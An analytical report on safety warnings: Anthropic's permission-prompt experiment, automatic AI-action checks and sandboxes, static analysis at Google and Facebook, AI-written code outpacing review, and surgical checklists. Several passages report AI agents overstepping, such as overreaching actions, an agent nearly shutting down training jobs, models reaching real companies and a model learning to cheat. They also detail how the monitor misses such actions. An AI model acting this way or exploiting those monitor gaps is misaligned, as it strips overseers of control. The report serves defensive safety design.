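To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

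Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who approve everything quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often.

Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, and may also have cared less than usual because they were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, so the 13.6% figure is better evidence that people can miss obvious dangers than of how often they do.

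These testers would have added little to the automatic check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits commercially when its agents can work for longer without interruption.

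### Isolation and automatic checks

A company can reduce permission prompts by limiting what the agent can do. In a sandbox, Claude Code can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. It works freely within those limits and asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic found that this reduced prompts by 84% in its own use. The remaining prompts are also more likely to matter, because each concerns something outside the limits.

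The 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts, not in harm. But like a security key, a sandbox protects people even when they aren't paying attention, provided someone has set it up correctly. Anthropic says a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network to be effective. Each new task may need its own settings, which takes work, and in the hacking evaluations, Claude models reached real companies when connections that were supposed to be closed were open.

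An automatic check takes less setup but makes its own mistakes. Anthropic's version lets routine actions through and runs the rest past a quick filter, which flags anything that might be dangerous. A slower second stage then reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to block it. In March, Anthropic published how each arrangement performed on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping.

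| Arrangement | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of which go too far. The quick filter alone would wrongly block about 850 actions and miss one or two of the dangerous ones. Both stages together would wrongly block about 40 and miss three or four. Adding the slower stage therefore avoids about 800 needless interruptions but lets through about two more dangerous actions. That might be acceptable if those two actions lose an afternoon's work, but not if they delete a customer database.

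The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share it missed in tests with attacks designed by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this does not predict the rate in ordinary use.

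In its March post, Anthropic says the automatic check is better than no safeguard, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully. On 14 August the company made the check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It was already the default for Anthropic's own staff, and had stopped an agent there from issuing commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

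The change moves responsibility from many users to the few people who design the check. A flaw in the check can affect everyone who relies on it, whereas one developer's lapse affects one project. The flaw may also go unnoticed, as happened when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for eleven months. Anthropic has kept some human review. The agent goes back to asking for permission if the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

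People who see only a few important requests may read them more carefully, but they may also assume that the automatic check has already caught anything dangerous. A company could test this by occasionally showing staff a dangerous-looking request that cannot run, as in the experiment, and counting how many people refuse it.

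## Automated code checks at Google and Facebook

Programmers ignored automatic warnings long before AI agents began asking them for permission. Many of those warnings came from static analysis, which examines a program's code for likely errors without running it. One check at Google, for example, finds where a programmer has given a function two values in the wrong order, so that a test meant to catch missing data always passes. A similarly simple check would have caught "goto fail", a bug reported in 2014 that made widely used encryption software accept invalid certificates.

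Static analysis is only useful if engineers read the warnings and correct the code. This takes time from their own projects, while much of the benefit goes to users and to whoever would otherwise have to trace the fault later. Google and Facebook both had tools that found real errors, but engineers mostly ignored the warnings until the companies changed how they delivered them.

### Google's three failed attempts

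*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to get engineers to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for error-prone patterns in Java programs. The first attempt began in 2006, when Google started running FindBugs every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the list. The dashboard was separate from the tools they worked in, and it mixed new problems with old ones.

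A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but only 640 were fixed (16% of those reviewed). Many of the others were real errors that did too little harm to be worth fixing.

Bug reports sometimes worked much better. Slides from Google in 2009 describe a six-month service in which staff sorted several thousand warnings and filed over 1,000 bug reports. Engineers fixed more than 700 of the reported bugs, and the staff learned to rank warnings by how likely engineers were to fix them. But the sorting took about 650 hours, or nearly an hour for each fix, not counting the repairs themselves. Late warnings can therefore lead to fixes if an expert first removes the ones engineers would ignore, though Sadowski,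 Aftandilian and colleagues concluded that Google was too big to keep doing this by hand.

The third attempt showed the warnings during code review, when a second engineer checks each change before it joins the company's shared code. Google's later system succeeded at this stage, but the first version failed. It sometimes presented old problems as new, and engineers could each filter the warnings differently, so two people discussing the same change might see different lists. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that results also often arrived late or out of date. Engineers lost confidence in the warnings, and Google dropped the system in 2011 when it replaced its review software. In 2014, only 35 developers still ran FindBugs themselves, and 20 of them ran it just once.

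### Warnings that are right but useless

People who write analysis tools usually call a warning a false positive if it is wrong. Google instead adopted the term "effective false positive" for any warning the developer doesn't act on, even if it is correct. A wrong warning isn't an effective false positive if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read.

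One of Google's checks warned programmers when they passed too many values to a function that inserts values into text. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because they had counted the values and found the right number. But the function recognised only one kind of placeholder, and they had used others. Although the check was right every time, its owners rewrote the message to say which placeholder the function accepts, and the complaints stopped. If the owners had counted only technical mistakes, they would have had no reason to rewrite the message.

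Google built its next system, Tricorder, around this measure. It shows warnings during code review, normally only on lines the author has just changed, and most checks are expected to finish within five to ten minutes. Everyone on a project sees the same warnings. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to address a warning, and either can click "Not useful", which sends a bug report to the team that owns the check. If "Not useful" clicks on a check exceed 10%, Google switches it off until its owners improve it. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues found that this threat and pride in their work made the owners keen to fix problems.

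Google holds some checks to a higher standard and runs them in the compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A developer whose code fails one of these checks can't continue until the error is fixed, so Google allows them essentially no effective false positives. Before turning on a check, its owners fix every existing instance of the error in the company's code and send the fixes to the relevant teams for approval. In a survey of developers who received such fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy.

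By January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, and the system received about 250 "Not useful" clicks, roughly 5% of the two combined. This is not the rate of effective false positives, because Google's definition includes every ignored warning, and the button records only those that annoyed somebody enough to complain. Tricorder was already producing some 93,000 results a day in 2015, so most warnings probably got neither click. Some developers will have fixed the problem without clicking, and others will have ignored it. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues also admit that the 10% limit was a somewhat arbitrary choice at first, although they think it has suited developers well.

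They also stress that managers at Google typically don't require anyone to use static analysis. In practice, engineers have less choice than this suggests, because reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including the automatic ones, and nobody can ignore an error that stops the code from compiling. Google made the warnings both better and harder to avoid, so we can't tell from its experience which change mattered more.

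### Facebook's comparison of two routes

Facebook came closer to testing the effect of timing alone. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, a tool that tracks how data moves through many parts of a program. At first, Infer ran every night on all the code for Facebook's Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to solve them, but the developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on changes during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. O'Hearn dates this "stark lesson" to 2014 in the keynote slides *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*.

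The gap is too large to be chance, even with so few warnings in the first group. If developers had been inclined to fix 10% of the problems on the nightly list, the chance of their fixing none out of 25 would have been about 7%. At 70%, it would have been practically zero. But Facebook did not assign warnings to the two routes at random, and the routes differed in more than timing.

| | Nightly list | Code review |
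|---|---|---|
| Which problems | Any in the existing code | Normally only those the new change introduced |
| Who received them | Whoever the Infer team thought suitable | The author of the change |
| What the recipient was doing | Usually something else | Working on that code |
| Who else saw them | Not reported | The reviewer |
| State of the code | Already in the shared codebase | Not yet accepted |
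| Share fixed | Near zero | Over 70% |

The two routes probably also reported different bugs. Code in use for months has already been tested, and people will have found many of its serious errors. Google saw signs of this when it surveyed developers about the same kinds of error caught at different stages. The developers considered 74% of those caught by the compiler to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. Facebook's developers may have ignored some of the warnings on the nightly list because they mattered less.

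The 70% figure may also include some bugs that remain in the code. Facebook counts a warning as acted on when the author changes the code and the warning disappears, which could also happen if the author rearranged the code until Infer no longer recognised the problem. The rate also depends on the kind of error. Developers acted on about 50% of warnings about faults that occur when several parts of a program run at once, although they told the Infer team that they valued these warnings because such faults are hard to track down.

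The comparison is still useful because it used the same tool, with what the team believed was the same rate of wrong warnings (under 20%), and the difference was very large. It is good evidence that warnings that are early, relevant and sent to the right person work far better than a list, but weaker evidence about how much of the benefit comes from being early.

### The cost of returning to old work

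Facebook's developers explained that a warning about old code forces them to switch from one problem to another. A warning that Infer produced for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows what this involves. One line tries to get a date, and the next uses the result without checking whether it is empty. When it is, the program can crash. The empty result originates several functions away, and Infer's explanation of how it gets there has 61 steps.

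Suppose an engineer wrote those two lines this morning, and the warning arrives while a colleague is reviewing the change. The engineer remembers why the date is needed and what should happen without it, and might take 15 minutes to add a check and send the change back to the same reviewer.

If the warning arrives four months later, when the engineer is working on another project, they have to find the code, work out what it was for and read through the 61 steps. Other people may have built on the code since, so a repair could break their work. The engineer also needs a new reviewer, who has to learn the background too, and the repaired version has to go through testing and release. All this might well take two hours, and the program may have run for those four months without a visible crash.

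If fixing the bug saves an hour of trouble on average, it is worth 15 minutes but not two hours, so the engineer can be right to fix it on the first route and ignore it on the second. Herley makes the same argument about the effort of following security advice, but here the company can reduce the effort. The OpenSSL developers did fix this bug, along with 14 others that the Infer team reported, so a late warning can still work. But 15 carefully chosen reports to people responsible for encryption software are easier to deal with than a nightly list.

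### What carries over to safety evaluations

Like Facebook's nightly list, results from safety evaluations often arrive after the work is done and may go to someone who did not cause the problem. Delivering some results earlier should help for the same reasons, but the experience at Google and Facebook concerns ordinary software and can't show how large the benefit would be.

Speed is one obstacle, because a code check can finish in ten minutes, while a thorough test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may take days or weeks. A company could run a short version on each copy of a model saved during training and keep the full test for later. The short tests would miss some dangers, so a good result from one shouldn't count as approval for release. Automated review of training environments, as at Anthropic, is even closer to code review, because the person who built the environment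 is still working on it and can correct it.

Early results matter more when problems are harder to fix. A programmer can often fix a code warning with one line, but a model that has learned to cheat may need further training. Anthropic caught Claude Mythos Preview's bad habits partway through training and lost only three days. The same discovery a week before a launch would have been harder to act on, and people would have had more reason to argue that it didn't matter.

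Google's criteria for a good warning are harder to meet. A warning in code review has to be easy to understand, come with guidance on how to fix the problem, and seem worthwhile at least 90% of the time. A report that a model "sometimes deceives its users" meets none of these. It would be more useful if it included the conversations in which this happened, the number of attempts and how many involved deception, and the training data or environment that the testers suspect. Often the testers won't know the cause, and the company will then have to pay someone to investigate before the result goes to a product team.

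Facebook routes warnings from its security tool, Zoncolan, according to how reliable they are. The tool comments directly on an engineer's change only for types of problem it detects very reliably. Less certain warnings go to a security engineer on call, who can block the change and help the author rewrite it. The rest go to a dashboard for security specialists. Distefano and colleagues report that the tool caught 211 severe problems during review in one six-month period, and another 122 in code already in the shared codebase. The dashboard works because searching it is part of the specialists' job, whereas Google's engineers had to leave their own work to visit one. An AI company could send clear failures straight to the team that caused them and have safety staff look into ambiguous ones first.

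Copying Google's habit of switching off unpopular checks would be dangerous. OpenAI's monitor raised a genuine alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the run continued. By Google's definition, that made the alert an effective false positive, and enough alerts like it would have counted against the monitor. Google can let developers judge because it can usually fix a bug after release at fairly low cost, and the developers know reasonably well which bugs matter. Staff who train a model are less able to judge a rare danger that would mostly harm outsiders. For a similar reason, Facebook accepts more false warnings about security and privacy than about other errors.

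An AI company can still use the measure if it considers that either the check or the people who ignored the warning could be at fault. Someone outside the team could examine a sample of ignored warnings each month. The owners of the check should make it more accurate if a warning was wrong. If the warning was right, they may need to reword it or send it to someone else, but if the recipients understood it and still ignored it, their manager should deal with the problem.

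### Code review when AI writes the code

Warnings in code review work only while people are reviewing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI tools within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got accepted per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

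The company roughly reached its target after ten months, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before the shift | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
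| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer did as much detailed review as before, still commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume suggests that the company had about two thirds more pull requests with human comments than before. The number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold, and most of the extra code did not get detailed human review.

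A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may still have read it carefully, as may someone who accepts a permission prompt. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers typically had more to read in each one.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs afterwards. These measures are crude, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they had no records of outages or customer-reported defects, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch, but the study can't settle this because nobody carefully reviewed a sample of the changes that only software had checked.

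These results come from one company that was keen on AI and set no limit on spending for the tools, and its engineers chose when to start using them. The effect on review could be smaller elsewhere. The results are still a warning for AI companies, whose own engineers now use AI to write much of their code, including some of the code that monitors and contains AI agents.

When AI writes the code, the reason for warning people during review also changes. Facebook's developers liked early warnings because they still had the code in mind, but someone who asked an agent to write it may never have had it in mind. Clear warnings may become easier to act on, because the agent can correct a simple error immediately without interrupting other work. Uncertain warnings still need a person's judgement, and the company in the study was sending fewer of its changes to human reviewers.

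Its target counted accepted pull requests, so a team could meet it while human review declined. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. An AI company might, for example, let software approve a correction to a help page but require an engineer to read and explain any change to the sandbox that keeps its agents off the internet.

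## Surgical checklists: the same practice with different results

Hospitals record deaths and complications after surgery, which are the harms a surgical checklist is meant to prevent. Since 2008, thousands of hospitals have adopted much the same checklist, some as part of a research project, some through a long voluntary programme, and others because their government was about to publish their compliance. Their results differed greatly, and researchers still disagree about why.

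### What the team does at each pause

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, describe the three pauses:

1. Before the anaesthetic, at least the nurse and the anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, consent, the procedure and the marked site. They check that the blood-oxygen monitor works, ask about allergies, and prepare for breathing problems or heavy bleeding.
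2. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the likely duration and the expected blood loss. The anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns, and the team checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.
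3. Before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms the name of the procedure, the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and the label on any specimen. The team then discusses equipment problems and the patient's recovery.

Most items on the checklist confirm that somebody has done a task. Others require a conversation, and a tick on a form is poor evidence that anyone listened. The checklist takes only minutes, but everyone has to stop at the same time, including a surgeon who may be running late, and the patient gets nearly all the benefit.

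### The first study, in eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% (roughly 56 patients) to 0.8% (roughly 32), and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

These hospitals were well prepared. Each had a local researcher in charge and management's support, and at first used the checklist in no more than four operating rooms. The lead researchers visited every site.

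The study had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the improvement. Haynes and colleagues considered so large a change unlikely to happen by itself in under a year, and found no important differences between the two groups of patients. People may also work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study even when no observer was present.

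The results from individual hospitals give some clues about how the checklist worked. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mainly because wound infections became much rarer. Among patients there who needed antibiotics, the share who got them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. At another hospital, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and this did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, may have helped, or the drop may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

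In the 2009 study's four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The study was therefore weaker evidence about deaths in such hospitals than its headline figure suggested.

### Ontario's mandate

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publicly report their use of the checklist from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before the checklist with those in a three-month period after it. The study excluded the three months immediately before and after the checklist's introduction, and covered more than 215,000 procedures.

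After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations overall. But after adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and no hospital had a significant change in deaths.

This was also a before-and-after study without comparison hospitals. Its complication figures came from administrative records, which are less reliable than following patients or reading their charts, although such records are much less likely to miss a death than a complication.

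### South Carolina's voluntary programme

All 61 acute care hospitals in South Carolina pledged to adopt the checklist, according to Relias Media's *South Carolina ORs adopt surgery checklist*. They could also join a voluntary twelve-part programme, which its organisers describe in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Each hospital set up a leadership team that included clinicians and executives. Staff actively helped introduce the checklist, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017).

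By December 2013, 14 hospitals had completed the programme. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared their death rates with those of 44 other hospitals in the state. The two groups' rates had followed similar trends before the programme and then diverged.

| Hospitals | How they adopted the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative change |
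|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in the 2009 study | Research project with local leaders | 1.5% | 0.8% | −47% |
| 101 in Ontario | Compulsory public reporting | 0.71% | 0.65% | −8% |
| 14 in South Carolina | Completed the voluntary programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | −16% |
| 44 others in South Carolina | Did not complete it | 3.50% | 3.71% | +6% |

The death rates in different studies aren't directly comparable. The South Carolina rates cover only patients who stayed in hospital, whereas 61% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery.

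The researchers estimated a 22% difference in deaths between the two South Carolina groups by comparing how much each group had changed. This method removes any fixed difference between the hospitals, such as one group always treating sicker patients. More than a quarter of the 22% difference came from the rise in deaths at the other hospitals, although that rise could be due to chance.

The method can't remove the effect of self-selection. Energetic managers may get their hospital through a long programme and also hire more nurses or improve intensive care, while a hospital that loses its head of surgery may drop out and also provide worse care. Relias Media reported that all 58 hospitals had taken part to some degree, so the comparison group included hospitals that had started and not finished. *Surgical team member assessment of the safety of surgery practice* (2015) surveyed staff at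 38 participating hospitals, but only 14 completed the programme.

Haynes acknowledged that other differences between the hospitals might explain the result, according to HeraldNet. The data came from discharge claims and death records, so they can't show whether teams at the 14 hospitals used the checklist better. Researchers could have offered the programme to hospitals in random order and compared the early ones with those still waiting.

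### Ticked boxes and incomplete checklists

The most common explanation for Ontario's result is paper compliance. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape wrote that "gaming is universal", and that whoever has to document a required checklist will make sure every box is ticked (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). In Ontario, an operating-room nurse often decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and might have had to explain any empty box to both a manager and the surgeon.

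Evidence from elsewhere makes this plausible. England and Wales required all hospitals to adopt the checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. Almost all British hospitals reported that they had done so, but observers found that teams followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who led the team that helped the WHO develop the checklist, cites this finding from other people's research in *When checklists work and when they don't*, his reply to the Ontario study. Urbach and colleagues themselves cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations after it became compulsory.

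At the Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients before its introduction, while those whose teams skipped it had 57% higher odds. Much of this difference must come from which patients got a full checklist, since teams are most likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is already in danger. Across all the hospital's patients, deaths fell by about 15%, according to Patient Safety Solutions. This figure is a better guide to what the hospital gained, because it includes patients whose teams did not complete the checklist.

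Nobody observed Ontario's operating rooms for the study, so it can't show how often teams really used the checklist. Gawande compares this to running a drug trial without knowing whether the patients took the drug. His criticism is fair if the question is whether the checklist works when teams use it. But the ministry also needed to know whether requiring hospitals to report its use would save lives, and answering that question means including teams that ticked the boxes without talking.

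### Preparation and surgeons' objections

Critics also blame the way Ontario introduced the checklist. Healthy Debate (2015) reported the view that a ministry had imposed it without first winning over surgical teams. In an interview with PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Leape said introducing a checklist properly takes a great deal of support and training, and leaders should begin by listening to staff.

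In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used some special intervention or educational programme, and nine had customised the checklist. Gawande therefore overstated the case when he described the province's programme as having no team training or local adaptation. But the province did not require formal team training, and a hospital could have counted a short lecture as education. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited. If early adopters were more enthusiastic, as the researchers assumed, this is slight evidence against the idea that reluctance explains the result.

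*Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reports that the most common barrier in earlier research was resistance from individual team members, especially senior doctors. A senior surgeon who won't stop talking or put down an instrument can make the checklist pause useless for everyone else.

Some surgeons have reasonable objections. Surgeon David Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues point out in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that hospitals had long required many of the checklist items. North American surgical teams had marked the site, checked the patient's identity and monitored blood oxygen for years, so it was unclear how a form could improve on what they already did.

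Before the checklist, teams at two of the 2009 study's four hospitals in high-income countries confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud for only 10% and 47% of patients. With the checklist, they did so for 97% and 90%. Surgeons may sincerely believe that their team always does something it often skips. Figures from their own operating room would probably persuade them more than a trial in eight distant cities.

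Training doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although infections after bowel surgery fell by half.

### Low statistical power or a smaller effect

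Gawande also argued that the Ontario study was too small to tell whether the fall in deaths was real. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that more than 200,000 procedures were enough to detect the large effects reported earlier. Both can be right, because detecting a smaller effect takes a larger study.

The Ontario study's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which is incompatible with a fall close to the 47% in the 2009 study. Gawande cites an 18% fall in deaths in a programme for US military veterans that gave teams a day of training. A rough calculation from the width of the Ontario interval suggests that the study had almost a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a true fall of 18%, but less than a four-in-ten chance of detecting one of 10%. The objection that the study lacked statistical power therefore holds only if the true effect in Ontario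 was small.

Critics said that the study included many low-risk operations and ended too soon. Gawande noted, for example, that a fifth of the procedures were on eyes. But among patients who stayed in hospital, who were at much higher risk, deaths also fell by about 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%. Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods. In the veterans' programme, though, deaths began to fall after three months and kept falling for a year, so Ontario's teams might have improved later.

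Urbach and colleagues suspect that early studies exaggerated the benefit. All the checklist's parts together should not have been enough to halve deaths, and earlier estimates suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. They also warn that some studies count only patients with completed checklists and so leave out emergencies. This criticism applies to the Dutch comparison but not to the 2009 study, which enrolled patients consecutively whether or not their team had completed every step.

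The checklist probably reduces harm in hospitals that are already fairly safe, but by much less than half. According to PSNet, randomised trials have since found benefits, while results in ordinary use have been mixed. Incomplete use probably reduced the effect in Ontario further, but the published data can't show whether the checklist was weak or whether it was good and teams ignored it.

### A mandate with support in Scotland

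Scotland also made the checklist compulsory, but introduced it through a national patient-safety programme. According to Gawande, the programme had a local champion in every hospital and kept monitoring and supporting the teams for years. *The WHO Safe Surgery Checklist*, a study by Ramsay and others, examined whether a mandate introduced this way could match South Carolina's improvement.

Deaths among surgical patients in Scottish hospitals fell by 36.6% in relative terms, as summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 while it was being introduced, and 0.019 afterwards. Other hospital patients had no such improvement, so a general improvement in the hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

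Better surgical techniques or other parts of the safety programme could still have contributed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that checklists fail because they are compulsory. Ontario and Scotland both had mandates, while South Carolina's successful hospitals had volunteered. Scotland and South Carolina both gave teams sustained help. Three places are too few to prove that the help made the difference, especially as researchers measured deaths differently in each.

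### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Programmes against infections in intensive care also had the problem of getting clinicians to follow simple steps every time. Doctors often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports on 103 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff were asked to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

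The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Each unit received regular reports of its own infections. Nurses could also stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. OpenAI's responders seem to have lacked this kind of authority in June 2026.

Those reports let staff see whether their practices were working, which surgical teams can rarely do. The typical Ontario hospital performed about 650 procedures in three months, so at the provincial average it would expect four or five deaths. One death more or less would change its rate by about a fifth, so staff could not tell from their own figures whether the checklist was working. Catheter infections, by contrast, were common enough in many units for staff to see a change, and staff could trace an infection to a procedure they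 had done themselves.

Peer pressure may have helped too. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) argue that the programme created a close network of units whose members did not want to fall behind. The researchers worked out this explanation after the programme had succeeded, and one of them, Peter Pronovost, had led it.

England then tried to repeat the result. *"Matching Michigan"* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) studied a programme that units joined in four groups at different times, so that units still waiting served as a comparison. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months. But they did not fall faster after staff were trained, and infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care fell too. The researchers concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider national trend.

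Michigan's study had no comparison group, so a general trend may also explain some of its improvement. A fall that large and quick is unlikely to be only a trend, but England's results are a good reason to doubt that the programme caused all of it. A simple before-and-after comparison in England would have shown a 60% fall, which researchers might have credited to the training.

### What feedback usually achieves

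These programmes include giving staff figures on their own performance, which researchers have tested many times. In medicine this is called audit and feedback, which means measuring what professionals do, comparing it with a standard and giving them the result. The latest edition of *Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, includes 292 randomised studies, with evidence up to June 2020.

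Feedback typically has a small effect. In the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger studies, the average improvement was 6.2 points. If staff had been following a practice for 60 of every 100 patients, feedback would typically raise this to between 63 and 66.

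Feedback helped more where performance had been poor. It also seemed to work better when it covered the person's own work, came with a specific plan for improvement, and involved a respected colleague they already knew. Comparing people with the best performers was associated with larger gains, but comparing them with the average was not, perhaps because a surgeon who learns they are about average has little reason to change.

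Most of this advice comes from comparing different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback support only some of it, including comparison with peers. The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Most of the studies concerned doctors' prescriptions and test orders, which are easier to measure than whether a surgical team had a useful conversation. Studies that gave feedback repeatedly found smaller effects than those that gave it once, which the reviewers had not expected. Researchers may have repeated the feedback where the habit was hardest to change, or staff may have stopped reading the reports.
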